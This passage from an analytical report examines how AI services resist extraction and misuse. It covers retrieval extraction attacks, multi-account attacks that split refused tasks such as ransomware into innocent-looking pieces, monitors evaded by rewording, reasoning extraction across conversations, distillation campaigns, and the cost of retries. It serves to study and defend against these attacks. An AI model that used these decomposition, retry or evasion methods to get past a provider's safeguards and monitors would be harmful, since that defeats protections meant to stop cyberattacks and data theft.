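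Another defence set a relevance threshold. The system normally retrieves the best matches even if they are poor, but with a threshold it ignores any document whose similarity to the question is too low. (This compares the question with the documents, not with earlier questions.) The next table shows how many different documents each attack reached, as a share of all the documents the system retrieved for it:

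| What the attacker sent | No defence | With a relevance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Text matched to randomly chosen topics | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| Text unlike anything found so far | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Text continuing passages already found | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| Ordinary-looking questions (IKEA) | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold roughly halved the first three figures and reduced the fourth more, but it hardly affected attacks whose questions were relevant to the collection. The rise for IKEA doesn't necessarily mean that more documents leaked, because the figures are shares and can go up if the threshold removes more repeats than new documents.

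Qi and colleagues found that a stricter similarity threshold gave the best protection. At 0.5 or 0.7, nearly every attack retrieved almost nothing. IKEA's questions typically scored about 0.4 against the documents, so most of them no longer retrieved anything. But recall, the share of relevant documents that the system finds, fell sharply as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. IKEA's questions resemble an ordinary user's, so a threshold that stops them will probably stop many ordinary users' questions too. A patient who describes a sore knee in everyday words might then get an answer that ignores the relevant consultation.

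Asking the model to summarise the documents instead of repeating them is less disruptive. In a separate test on Vietnamese medical texts, this reduced the overlap between replies and documents from 100% to about 4% for the random-token attack. IKEA's replies overlapped by only 2% even without a defence. Such low overlap would seriously hinder someone trying to copy a novel word for word, but someone who wants to know a diagnosis doesn't need the original wording.

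An operator can also have a model rewrite the whole collection in advance, so the original text is never available to repeat. In tests on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections, rewriting reduced how similar replies were in meaning to the documents more than summarizing did. The estimated cost was $1.60 for 1,300 Pokémon entries, but $6,097 and more than ten days of processing for 517,000 emails. Users don't face refusals or missing documents, but a rewritten passage that still answers their questions will also answer an attacker's.

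The benchmark's results also count against similarity filters. When Qi and colleagues made each attacking question less like the attacker's earlier ones, all six attacks reached a larger share of new documents. With no defence in place, IKEA's share rose from 24.5% to 35.5%. An attacker who wants to copy a collection therefore has a reason to avoid repetition even when no filter checks for it.

Retrieval gives the operator one firm limit. If the system passes at most four documents to the model for each question, and the model hasn't seen the collection in training, then 100 questions can expose at most 400 documents. The medical collection has about 112,000 consultations, so copying all of it from one account would take at least 280 days under a quota of 100 questions a day. If only a quarter of the retrieved documents were new, as with IKEA, it would take more than three years. The limit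 doesn't protect a particular patient's consultation, because one well-aimed question may be enough to retrieve it.

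## Many accounts: when the limit counts the wrong unit

Under a quota of 100 questions a day, copying the medical consultations takes at least 280 days from one account, but only one day from 280 accounts. No account exceeds its quota, and the person who holds them all gets the same documents. A per-account cap limits what each account receives, but not what someone can extract by combining answers from many accounts.

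### One person posing as many

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur introduced the term in a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, where computers connect directly to one another. He argued that one party can practically always pose as many unless a trusted authority vouches for each identity. The provider of a language model service could be that authority, but an email address and a card number are weak evidence that each account belongs to a different party.

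If an attacker can use all the accounts at the same time, then

time = answers needed ÷ (number of accounts × cap per account)

With a quota of 100 requests a day on each account, this gives:

| Accounts | Task of four requests | Nine-digit code, 591 answers | 16 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First day | Sixth day | 438 years |
| 10 | First day | First day | 44 years |
| 1,000 | First day | First day | 160 days |
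| 24,000 | First day | First day | Seventh day |

An attacker with six accounts can get the code in a day. Even if each question depends on the previous answer, the attack would need only half an hour at three seconds per reply. The four-request task fits within one account's quota, but spreading it over four accounts hides it from any defence that keeps a separate history for each user.

### Two situations with the same record

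Sun, Zhao and colleagues distinguish a linkable group, the requests that a service can trace to one user, from what they call an access coalition, a party that can pool all the answers it receives. One coalition's requests may fall into many linkable groups. An office account may also be a single linkable group even though several people use it and never share answers.

Suppose three new accounts each ask for one piece of a ransomware program, and each piece also has an innocent use. The accounts might all belong to one attacker, or to a backup programmer, a student and a shopkeeper who have never met. If the wording, timing and account details are the same either way, the service has to treat both cases alike. It can answer all three requests and risk completing an attacker's program, or block one and risk turning away an innocent user.

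Sun and colleagues prove that no amount of computation changes this. They give a defence the same random numbers in both situations and follow it one request at a time. The defence has seen the same thing in both, so its first decision must be the same, then its second, and so on. Examining the model's draft replies or internal workings doesn't help, because the service computes these from the same requests.

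The proof applies when the two records are identical. Real attackers may leave clues, and the proof doesn't establish how often they do. It also doesn't cover evidence from outside the requests, such as a verified identity or a trace of someone running the finished program.

### 91 tasks and the people who want the same things

To measure the problem, Sun and colleagues wrote 500 artificial programming tasks in computer security and ran them only in an isolated environment. They used nine to develop their procedure. Each of the other 491 had to meet three conditions:

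1. Two commercial models refused the whole task.
2. The attacker's own model, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 with its refusals removed, couldn't complete the task alone.
3. The attacker's model could split the task into requests that the protected service answered, and the combined answers passed the task's tests.

The commercial models refused all 491 tasks when asked directly, but 262 could still be completed in pieces. The others could not be completed because some of the code didn't work, either on its own or when combined.

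The researchers then had language models write harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality, which the paper calls operations. A harmless request counted as matched only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The main benchmark keeps the 91 tasks for which every operation had at least ten matched requests. These tasks have 365 operations and 11,393 matched requests, or about 31 per operation. A separate collection of 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from public chat logs, represents other users' traffic.

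A defence might do well on such a benchmark just by recognising the attacker's writing style. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the test, changing which request for each operation belonged to the attacker and treating the rest as harmless. The texts stayed the same, and only the recipients of the answers changed. An attack succeeded if the attacker received every operation needed for the task. As in the TwinGate test, false blocks were capped at 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones.

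### The price of blocking what looks innocent

Suppose an attacker's task needs three operations, and during the attack other people send 10 requests for the first, 20 for the second and 40 for the third. If the service can't tell the attacker's requests from theirs, the only certain way to stop the task is to block everyone who requests one of the operations. Blocking the first operation causes the fewest false blocks, 10.

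*D* is the total of these cheapest numbers over all protected tasks, and *B* is the average number of false blocks the service will accept during one attack. If the attacker makes one attempt per operation, then the best any defence can do is

attack success rate = max(0, 1 − *B* ÷ *D*)

The max only keeps the result from falling below zero. In the example, *D* is 10, so a service that accepts an average of four false blocks can stop 40% of attacks. Before each attack, it chooses at random whether to block every request for the chosen operation (40% of the time) or none. No rule can do better, because each request that looks the same as the attacker's has the same chance of being blocked.

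In the benchmark, stopping every attack requires *D* = 1,998 false blocks, or 17.54% of the matched requests. The 1% cap allows only about 114 false blocks, and at that level the attacker still succeeds 94.3% of the time.

The service has to make one random decision for all the tasks together. If it decided separately and stopped each of the 91 tasks 90% of the time, an attacker who needed only one would almost certainly get one through. With a single decision, all 91 fail together 90% of the time.

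An operator can also concentrate on the tasks it can stop by blocking the fewest matched requests. These tasks have a necessary operation that few people want for innocent reasons. Stopping a quarter of all tasks this way blocks 2.23% of matched requests but leaves the other three quarters open. The formula assumes that no two tasks share an operation. When Sun and colleagues made tasks share 80% of their operations, the proportion of matched requests blocked to stop every task fell to 13.41%, since one block could then interrupt several tasks.

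### Regular customers and strangers

The formula also assumes that the accounts don't help identify the attacker. How much they help depends on how legitimate requests are grouped, and Sun and colleagues worked out two extreme cases.

In the favourable case, legitimate requests for an operation keep coming from the same recognisable group, such as an established maker of backup software, while the attacker uses new accounts. The service picks one operation from each task, blocks the first request for it from any unknown group, and then lets that group through. This stops every attack and wrongly blocks about 0.80% of matched requests, or one per task across the 91 tasks.

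In the worst case, each legitimate user also appears as a new group. The rule then blocks all of them, and the cost rises to 17.54%. The requests and the rule are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the service can recognise its regular customers.

The researchers also tried 800 random groupings between the extremes, allowing 1% of matched requests to be blocked. The median attack success rate was 80%, and nine tenths of the results fell between 36% and 91%.

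Nobody knows where real services fall in this range, because public data doesn't show which accounts belong together or who shares answers. A business service whose customers sign long contracts is probably closer to the favourable end than a free chat page with thousands of new users a day. Even there, the 0.80% result depends on the attacker giving up after one block.

### Ten policies under the same caps

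Sun and colleagues tested eight defences that an operator could build, a baseline with no defence, and one policy with information that no real operator has. They chose each threshold on separate tasks and then applied it to two test sets. One set resembled the tasks used to train and tune the defences, and the other came from unfamiliar families of tasks. These are the results for an attacker who makes a single attempt:

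| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, unfamiliar tasks | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in one request | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety classifier on one request | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of requests, read by a judge | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
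| Running summary, read by a judge | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge given descriptions of protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge given neutral notes on past requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Comparison with the 365 known operations | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact record of operations released to all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

A judge here is a language model that reads requests and rates their risk. No policy that kept to the caps stopped more than a few percent of attacks. The running summary had a strong result on unfamiliar tasks, but it also blocked almost two thirds of the harmless requests for the same operations. Choosing new thresholds directly on the unfamiliar tasks didn't help much, since the best result at the 1% cap was still 96.3%.

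The exact record has special information about which operation each request would provide, and it blocks any request that would complete a task. When it counts answers to all users together, it stops every attack but blocks more than a fifth of matched requests. When it counts each linkable group separately, it causes no false blocks, but every attacker who uses a new account for each request succeeds. A hypothetical defence that also had information about who would combine the answers would stop every attack with no false blocks. All three have perfect information about what each request provides, so better reading of the text can't remove the differences between them.

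The judges' results are weaker evidence. Three of the judge policies and the cluster policy used a 2-billion-parameter model, because a 35-billion-parameter one would have cost too much, and it read at most 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched requests began with more than 400 characters of background, so the part it read didn't include the question. A better model that read the whole request might recognise protected operations better, but it still wouldn't have information about where the answers went.

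Sun and colleagues list other limitations of their experiments. The tasks are artificial and come from one field, and a model wrote the matched requests. The defences receive only requests, although some of the original systems also use replies or records of tool use. The provider of the commercial models could change them at any time.

Attack success also depends on how many innocent people want the same thing. On the unfamiliar tasks, with one matched innocent request for each of the attacker's, two of the judge policies reduced attack success to 40% and 65%. With more than eleven innocent requests for each, every policy within the caps on false blocks let at least 99% of attacks through. Such a cap may therefore be easier to meet for an obscure subject than for ordinary programming.

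Operators may also disagree with the researchers about what to count. In one simulation, only 0.061% of harmless requests were matched. At that share, an exact record that blocked a quarter of the matched requests would block about one harmless request in 6,450. Sun and colleagues reject this measure because adding unrelated traffic makes any defence look less disruptive. A general chat service might still accept that rate, but security researchers who lost a quarter of their requests would probably look for another provider.

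### Evidence that accounts belong together

The monitor described by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues does catch attacks spread over many accounts, because the parts of an attack often have something in common. Two accounts may mention the same target, for example, or work on the same file. It handles each request as follows:

1. A language model scores the conversation so far for suspicion.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector, and the monitor finds the nearest clusters of earlier conversations from all users.
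3. If the new conversation is fairly suspicious, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations from other sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together.
4. That model decides whether the service should refuse the request.

The method compares each request with a limited number of clusters instead of every past conversation, so it is fast enough for live use. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

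The attack this cross-account monitor looks for is hard to detect from one account's activity. A standard monitor caught it only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack, and the attacker could often take more than twice as many actions before being detected. In the test with a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 66% of attacks, while a standard monitor that interrupted the same share of harmless conversations caught 55%. To catch 85%, the standard monitor had to refuse something in 9.0% of harmless conversations, about twice as many as the cross-account monitor, which also detected attacks up to 31% sooner.

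Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, using 1,159 user identities. They found that changing names and vocabulary could split an attack across neighbouring clusters and delay its detection. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several related clusters. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who were refused in one account tried variations of the same attack in others, and these accumulated in the clusters.

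These results are compatible with the indistinguishability argument, since the monitor had clues that the argument assumes are absent. The test was also easier because its harmless traffic consisted of ordinary coding and web tasks, not requests for the same pieces of security work. Its rules counted every exploit exercise as forbidden, so it couldn't measure how often the monitor would stop a teacher or student with a good reason to do one. Even on this easier test, at the setting that caught 66% of attacks, the monitor would interrupt about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, which is a high share for a large service.

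The cluster policy in the table is a simplified version of this monitor that uses the small judge, and it blocked nothing at the chosen threshold. Its 100% attack success rate therefore doesn't show that the original monitor fails. Brown and colleagues themselves write that the monitor doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the parts can still hide the connection between them and complete some of the task.

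### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 667 per account. Under a quota of 100 requests a day, an average account would have finished its exchanges on the seventh day. Stretching the campaigns over a year would have required a limit of fewer than two requests a day per account, which would make the service nearly useless to everyone else.

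The average number of exchanges per account differed widely between campaigns. Moonshot AI's 3.4 million exchanges went through hundreds of accounts, so each account handled between 3,400 and 17,000. At a cap of 100 a day, those would have taken between one and six months, which could have seriously delayed the campaign, at least until Moonshot AI got more accounts. The other two campaigns together averaged only about 560 exchanges per account.

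It also isn't clear how long each account lasted. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access through commercial proxy services, and when the provider banned one account, a new one took its place. A low average may therefore partly reflect earlier bans. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The unrelated customers' requests would also have counted towards a cap, so an account could have reached it with fewer than 100 useful answers in a day.

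Links between the accounts exposed the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual researchers.

So these attackers could be linked, unlike those in the theorem, but the evidence is selective because a provider can report only the campaigns it finds. Finding one may also take a long time. The company detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, yet the campaign reached 13 million exchanges. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

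### Four prompts per user

A case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 is even harder to stop with a per-account cap. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that on July 24 and 25 the company saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern. That is an average of four prompts per user over two days, so even a cap of two requests a day would barely have affected the average user.

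A similarity filter would have needed a history shared by all accounts to connect these prompts. By July 28 the number of suspicious users had grown to 15,000, and OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation that day.

The operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, which the service returned in encrypted form. They moved it to another conversation, where the model reproduced it as readable text. OpenAI says that the operators did not break its encryption or reach stored user conversations. Johnson reports that the company banned accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. It also fixed the fault that let encrypted reasoning from one conversation become readable in another. This fix reduces what an answer can reveal, so it works regardless of how many accounts an attacker has.

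OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, but published no technical evidence for this and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. The 15,000 suspicious users may therefore include separate groups, or people uninvolved in the campaign. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats protecting individual requests and investigating coordinated campaigns as separate layers of defence.

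### What the agencies advise

The September 2026 advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's report. It describes a grey market of proxies, known as transfer stations, that get around regional restrictions and make requests harder to trace. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* also mentions central systems that route requests across models and providers and automatically clean the data attached to each request. This removes some of the clues a provider would use to link accounts.

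Part of the advice to providers is to watch for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately use the maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs suit another practice described in the advisory, in which teams of developers share premium subscriptions that a company has bought in bulk. Several people then draw on one allowance, so a per-account cap does restrict them. Providers watching for these signs would probably miss an account that sends four prompts and stops.

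NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to share intelligence, and they want cloud platforms and resellers to take part too. If a campaign divides its requests equally among three providers, each sees only a third of the evidence and may notice nothing unusual. Comparing network addresses or payment details could reveal the whole campaign. But a provider that shares these details about a suspected account may be sharing an innocent customer's data, and its mistake could lead several services to block that customer. Sharing descriptions of an attack without account details would carry less risk but link fewer accounts.

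A further recommendation is to subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less for training. This avoids revealing which accounts the provider has noticed. But it could be worse than a block for a customer flagged by mistake, who might unknowingly rely on a poorer answer. The advisory says that the distilling companies have sophisticated ways of evaluating quality to detect such countermeasures, which an ordinary customer probably lacks.

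### Tying accounts to people

Identity checks can make a cap effective again by limiting how many accounts one party can hold. Under a quota of 100 exchanges a day per account, cutting an attacker from 24,000 accounts to 1,000 would extend the collection of 16 million exchanges from seven days to 160. The cut would not delay a task that needs only four requests, but if all four had to come from one verified person, a stateful defence could judge them together.

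A cap per person requires everyone to prove who they are. Someone with questions about an illness or an abusive employer may not want a provider to keep their identity document next to their conversations, where a data breach could expose both. People without accepted documents would lose access altogether. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that strong identity checks reduce both privacy and access, and they list privacy-preserving credentials among the possible remedies. These credentials can show that a user has passed a check without revealing who the user is. To support a cap, they must also stop one person from appearing as many users.

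A provider can limit the burden by checking only some accounts. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes it says attackers exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Most users would notice no change, but the extra checks fall on students and small companies, who may have less paperwork than an established business.

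Paying customers already provide payment details, so checking these requires no new documents. DeepSeek's accounts show that a shared payment method can be a useful clue that accounts are connected. But if a school pays for 500 pupils with one card and the service treats them as one user, the pupils could exhaust their shared quota in minutes, or the service could mistake their homework for parts of an attack. The provider can avoid some of these errors by investigating accounts that share a card and combining their histories only when other evidence also links them. Free accounts have no payment details to compare, and a reseller may use one card for thousands of unrelated customers.

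None of these measures prevents real people from cooperating. The two colleagues who compared salary totals each had one genuine account, and a perfect identity check would have passed both. It would also pass verified users who are paid to ask questions for someone else.

A shared budget also limits attackers who cooperate, because it counts what the service has released to everyone. If 500 employees in an office share a quota of 100 questions a day about the nine-digit code, and each answer reveals 0.05 bits, the code is safe until the sixth day no matter how many accounts or accomplices the attacker has. The operator needs to know which questions concern the code, but not who is asking them. Few employees have a reason to ask about it, so a shared quota would seldom affect honest users unless somebody used it up on purpose.

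The same approach causes much more trouble when the protected information has many legitimate uses. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the exact record works like a shared budget for each protected task. It blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests, even though it made no errors in telling operations apart.

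## Retries after a block, and what each attempt costs

Most of the results for attacks using many accounts assumed that an attacker gives up after one block. Real attackers can change the request and ask again, and services usually allow this because honest users need a way to recover from a mistaken block.

### What each side learns from a block

Suppose a service blocks a request for a payment page, which could be part of a ransomware program or a shopkeeper's website. An attacker who sent it learns that this version is blocked and can try another. When one gets through, the attacker has the page and knows what to send next time.

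The operator learns much less, because the log records a blocked request for a payment page but not whether an attacker or a shopkeeper sent it. A retry doesn't identify the sender, since a shopkeeper who still needs the page will probably ask again too. Sun and colleagues prove that if nothing visible distinguishes the two, the service's record of its own blocks doesn't help either. To find out which blocks were correct, the operator needs outside evidence, such as a confirmed case of misuse.

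Retrying a refused request is ordinary, and Anthropic's programming interface can do it automatically. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a setting that sends the request to another of the company's models, which can usually answer it. That model is less capable on some subjects, so the retry may yield less than an answer from the first model would have.

### The chance of getting every piece

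Suppose an extraction needs *n* pieces, each attempt at a piece gets through with probability *r*, and the attacker tries each piece up to *R* times. All *R* attempts at one piece fail with probability (1 − *r*)^*R*. The attacker gets that piece otherwise, and needs all *n* of them, so

attack success rate = [1 − (1 − *r*)^*R*]^*n*

For a task of four pieces and a filter that lets through 30% of the attacker's requests, this gives:

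| Attempts at each piece | Chance of getting one piece | Chance of getting all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 51% | 7% |
| 5 | 83% | 48% |
| 10 | 97% | 89% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

A test that allowed one attempt would make this filter look excellent. With ten attempts, the same filter stops about one attack in nine.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but the real chance may be higher or lower. If a filter with a fixed rule blocks a request, it will block identical text every time. A filter that stores blocked requests can also make later attempts less likely to succeed. If each block halves the chance of the next attempt at the same piece, from 30% to 15% to 7.5% and so on, the attacker's chance of getting all four pieces stays below 6% no matter how often they try. But if a new account starts with a clean history, the chance for the next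 attempt returns to 30%. Sun and colleagues show that success approaches 100% as retries increase, but they also assume that the service is in the same clean state for each attempt.

### Limiting failures instead of requests

An ordinary query cap barely affects *R*. An attacker who tries each of four pieces up to ten times sends at most 40 requests, and about 13 on average, because they stop retrying a piece once it gets through. A token bucket that starts with ten credits and regains one every six seconds would allow all 40 in three minutes. A quota of 100 requests a day allows 25 attempts at each piece.

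A limit on failed attempts is much tighter. The service usually can't tell which attempts are for the same piece, so it would count all the blocks on an account and suspend the account when they reach a set number. For the same task and filter, the attacker's chance of finishing first is:

| Suspension at | Chance of getting all four pieces from one account |
|---|---|
| First block | 0.8% |
| Third block | 7% |
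| Fifth block | 19% |
| Tenth block | 58% |

False blocks tend to cluster, so suspending accounts at the third block could affect honest users. The shopkeeper who rewords a refused request twice could reach the limit within a minute. If false blocks were independent, someone who sends fifty requests a day, with a 0.2% chance of a false block on each, would have three in one day only about once in 7,000 days.

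If the service resets its count of blocks every day, an attacker can stop after the second block and continue the next morning. This task causes nine blocks on average, so it would take about five days. A permanent count prevents this, but it would eventually suspend almost every regular customer. The attacker can also open a new account and use the stored answers to ask only for the missing pieces.

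### Retries in the benchmark

Before running harder tests, Sun and colleagues checked that their benchmark of 91 tasks could register a successful defence. Under favourable conditions, a filter based on word patterns held attack success to 8.75%, and a comparison with known operations held it to zero. After one retry, the rates rose to 98.75% and 98.88%, and with five attempts both reached 100%.

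Those starting values aren't typical, since about 94% of attacks got past the same two defences in the main one-attempt test. If every attempt in a four-piece task had the same chance of getting through, one retry would raise 8.75% to only about 39%. The actual rise was larger, so the second attempt evidently had a much better chance than the first. The attacker could change the wording and the account between attempts.

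Defences that used a language model as a judge weakened more slowly over repeated attempts when few innocent people wanted the same things as the attacker. On unfamiliar tasks with one innocent request for each of the attacker's, attack success rates rose from 40% and 65% at one attempt to 84% and 100% at five. When innocent requests were more than eleven times as common as the attacker's, every policy that kept within the caps on false blocks let through every attack by the second attempt.

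Retries also weaken the most favourable account arrangement, in which the service recognises its regular customers and blocks only newcomers. That rule stopped every attack limited to one attempt, while blocking 0.80% of matched requests (harmless requests for the same things the attacker needs). If everyone is allowed two attempts, the attack success rate is 37%, and with sixteen attempts it is 92%.

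This rise comes from the 1% cap on blocked requests. The rule has to block every try to stop the attacker, and legitimate newcomers also retry. With two tries each, the rule would block about 1.6% of matched requests, so to stay within the cap, the service can apply it to only 63% of attacks. With sixteen tries, it can apply the rule to only 8%. For the median random grouping of accounts, the same effect raises attack success from 80% to almost 99%.

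Counting people instead of requests gives a different result. About 0.80% of legitimate users then fail to get an answer, whether the rule blocks them once or sixteen times. Sun and colleagues show that if the cap limits how many users never get through, the best achievable protection doesn't change with the number of retries. It's unclear which count is fairer, since sixteen blocks in a row waste more of a user's time than one.

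Sun and colleagues also measured what an attacker gains by learning from the service's decisions. An attacker with a fixed approach had a median success rate of 47.2% across 3,072 combinations of conditions. An automated attacker that adjusted its approach using only its record of answered and blocked requests reached 99.4%. Knowing every approach's true chance of success in advance would have raised this only to 99.8%. The defences didn't change during these trials. Repeatedly changing the filter might make the attacker's record less useful, but it would also make it harder for honest customers to predict which requests would work.

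### Anthropic's measures against repeated attempts

If retries are the problem, a service can make each one less likely to work, less rewarding or more expensive. Anthropic did all three in the autumn of 2026 to hinder distillation. Most of the details come from 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn on the company's announcement of October 12. Each measure affects a different part of the attacker's calculation:

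| Measure | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| Restricted access to the model's reasoning | Each answer reveals less |
| Classifiers that detect extraction attempts | Fewer attempts get through |
| Tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying | Fewer attempts per account |
| Charges for blocked requests | Each failure costs money |
| Bans | The attacker needs replacement accounts |

The service encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to customers, who send it back with each new turn so that the model can continue from it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers had been editing earlier parts of conversations to make the model reveal this reasoning as readable text. To prevent this, the service now returns an error if anything before the reasoning has changed.

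On the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account that uses the programming interface. On several slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, because Anthropic found the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Older accounts may therefore be more valuable to attackers.

With some models, only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can also reuse it. Attackers normally keep everything they have collected after a ban, but this restriction makes encrypted reasoning they haven't yet managed to read much harder to use from a new account.

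According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request refused before any output cost nothing and didn't count against rate limits, so an attacker could fail this way any number of times. All such refusals now count against the limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for them in three categories: biology, help with developing competing AI models, and attempts to extract reasoning. It doesn't charge for refusals on cybersecurity, where ordinary work can also trigger the classifier.

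Counting refusals makes little difference to an account that can send 4,000 requests a minute, so the tighter limits for repeated attempts probably matter more. 许 reports that Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt. Bans on this scale are routine for the company, which banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Distillers expect bans and replace the accounts they lose.

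### What the reduction measures

The reported cut of 90 to 99% appears to apply only to reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range. They can still collect ordinary answers. In Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The copy trained on summaries was therefore worse but still useful. The scores don't show how much of that ability the model had before this training.

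The fall cannot be attributed to the usage limits alone, because Anthropic gives one range for all its new methods together. It also calls the evidence early, and the charges had been in force for only 18 days when it published the figure. The check on edited conversations could have caused much of the fall by itself, because it reduces what attackers collect even if they send as many requests as before. To separate the effects, the company would have to introduce the measures at different times or apply each to a random selection of accounts.

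A company can also count only the extraction it detects, so its total would leave out extraction by any distillers who found a method that the classifiers miss. Others may have moved to another provider, which would protect Claude but leave the overall amount of distillation unchanged. Anthropic warned that attackers will switch to less protected models unless other companies adopt similar defences.

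### Customers stopped by mistake

According to 许, the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests only where the rate is that low. At a rate of 0.1%, a business that sends 100,000 harmless requests a day would have 100 of them blocked. If each had 1,000 tokens, the business would pay 50 cents for all 100, at an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens. It could easily lose more money from an interrupted task or a customer who gets no answer.

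The errors will affect some developers more than others. Developers often ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic lists such instructions as a common cause of refusals for reasoning extraction. If the instruction is part of a template, the service might refuse every request from that application. Software that keeps resending the template would then look like a persistent attacker and could also hit the tighter usage limits. Retrying on another model isn't recommended for this category of refusal. The developer has to change the instruction, and contact support if the service still refuses it.

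The restriction on reasoning affects some honest developers too. Applications that shorten long conversations, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through may stop working until someone updates them. As a temporary fix, developers can let the service drop the affected reasoning, but without it the model may produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

Stricter enforcement also costs the provider money. Anthropic indicated that it gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning away distillers.

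### The price of a completed extraction

An attacker who can keep buying accounts will eventually get every piece unless the chance of getting one is zero. What the defence then controls is the price. If the attacker keeps trying until all *n* pieces get through, the average number of blocks is

blocks = *n* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

and the average cost of the extraction is roughly

cost = *n* × price of an answer + blocks × (charge per block + price of an account ÷ blocks an account survives)

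The last term divides the price of each account by the number of blocks it survives. This slightly understates the total cost, because the attacker pays full price for the last account even if they don't use it fully.

All prices in this example are assumed. An answer costs 2 cents, a blocked request half a cent and a replacement account $5. The task has four pieces and each attempt has a 30% chance of success, so the attacker is blocked 9.3 times on average before getting all four.

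| What the service does | Average cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Blocks requests free of charge | $0.08 |
| Charges for each block | $0.13 |
| Also closes the account at the third block | $16 |
| The same, but a new account costs $50 | $156 |
| The same with $5 accounts, but only 3% of attempts get through | $216 |

Charging for blocked attempts adds about 5 cents, which wouldn't deter anyone. Closing accounts has a much larger effect if new ones are expensive. Identity checks can raise their price, while a free account that needs only an email address may cost almost nothing. A better classifier also has a large effect, since reducing the share of attempts that get through from 30% to 3% means almost fourteen times as many blocks for each successful attempt.

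The charge becomes more noticeable when there are thousands of failures. The jailbreak that started GPT-4.1 on the Harry Potter novel took 5,179 attempts, and the attack extracted 4% of the book, which sells for a few dollars. If the service had recognised every failed attempt, charging half a cent for each would have added about $26 to the attacker's costs, and closing the account at every third failure would have added about $8,600 in replacement accounts.

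But closing accounts after a fixed number of blocks isn't practical for large customers. The business with 100 false blocks a day would reach its third in about 45 minutes. A provider could instead act when blocks exceed a certain share of an account's requests, such as 1%. The attacker would then have to add ordinary requests to the 9.3 blocked ones, for a total of about 930. At 2 cents each, these would cost about $19, although shorter requests would be cheaper. Under a quota of 100 requests a day, the padding would also lengthen the attack from one day to ten.
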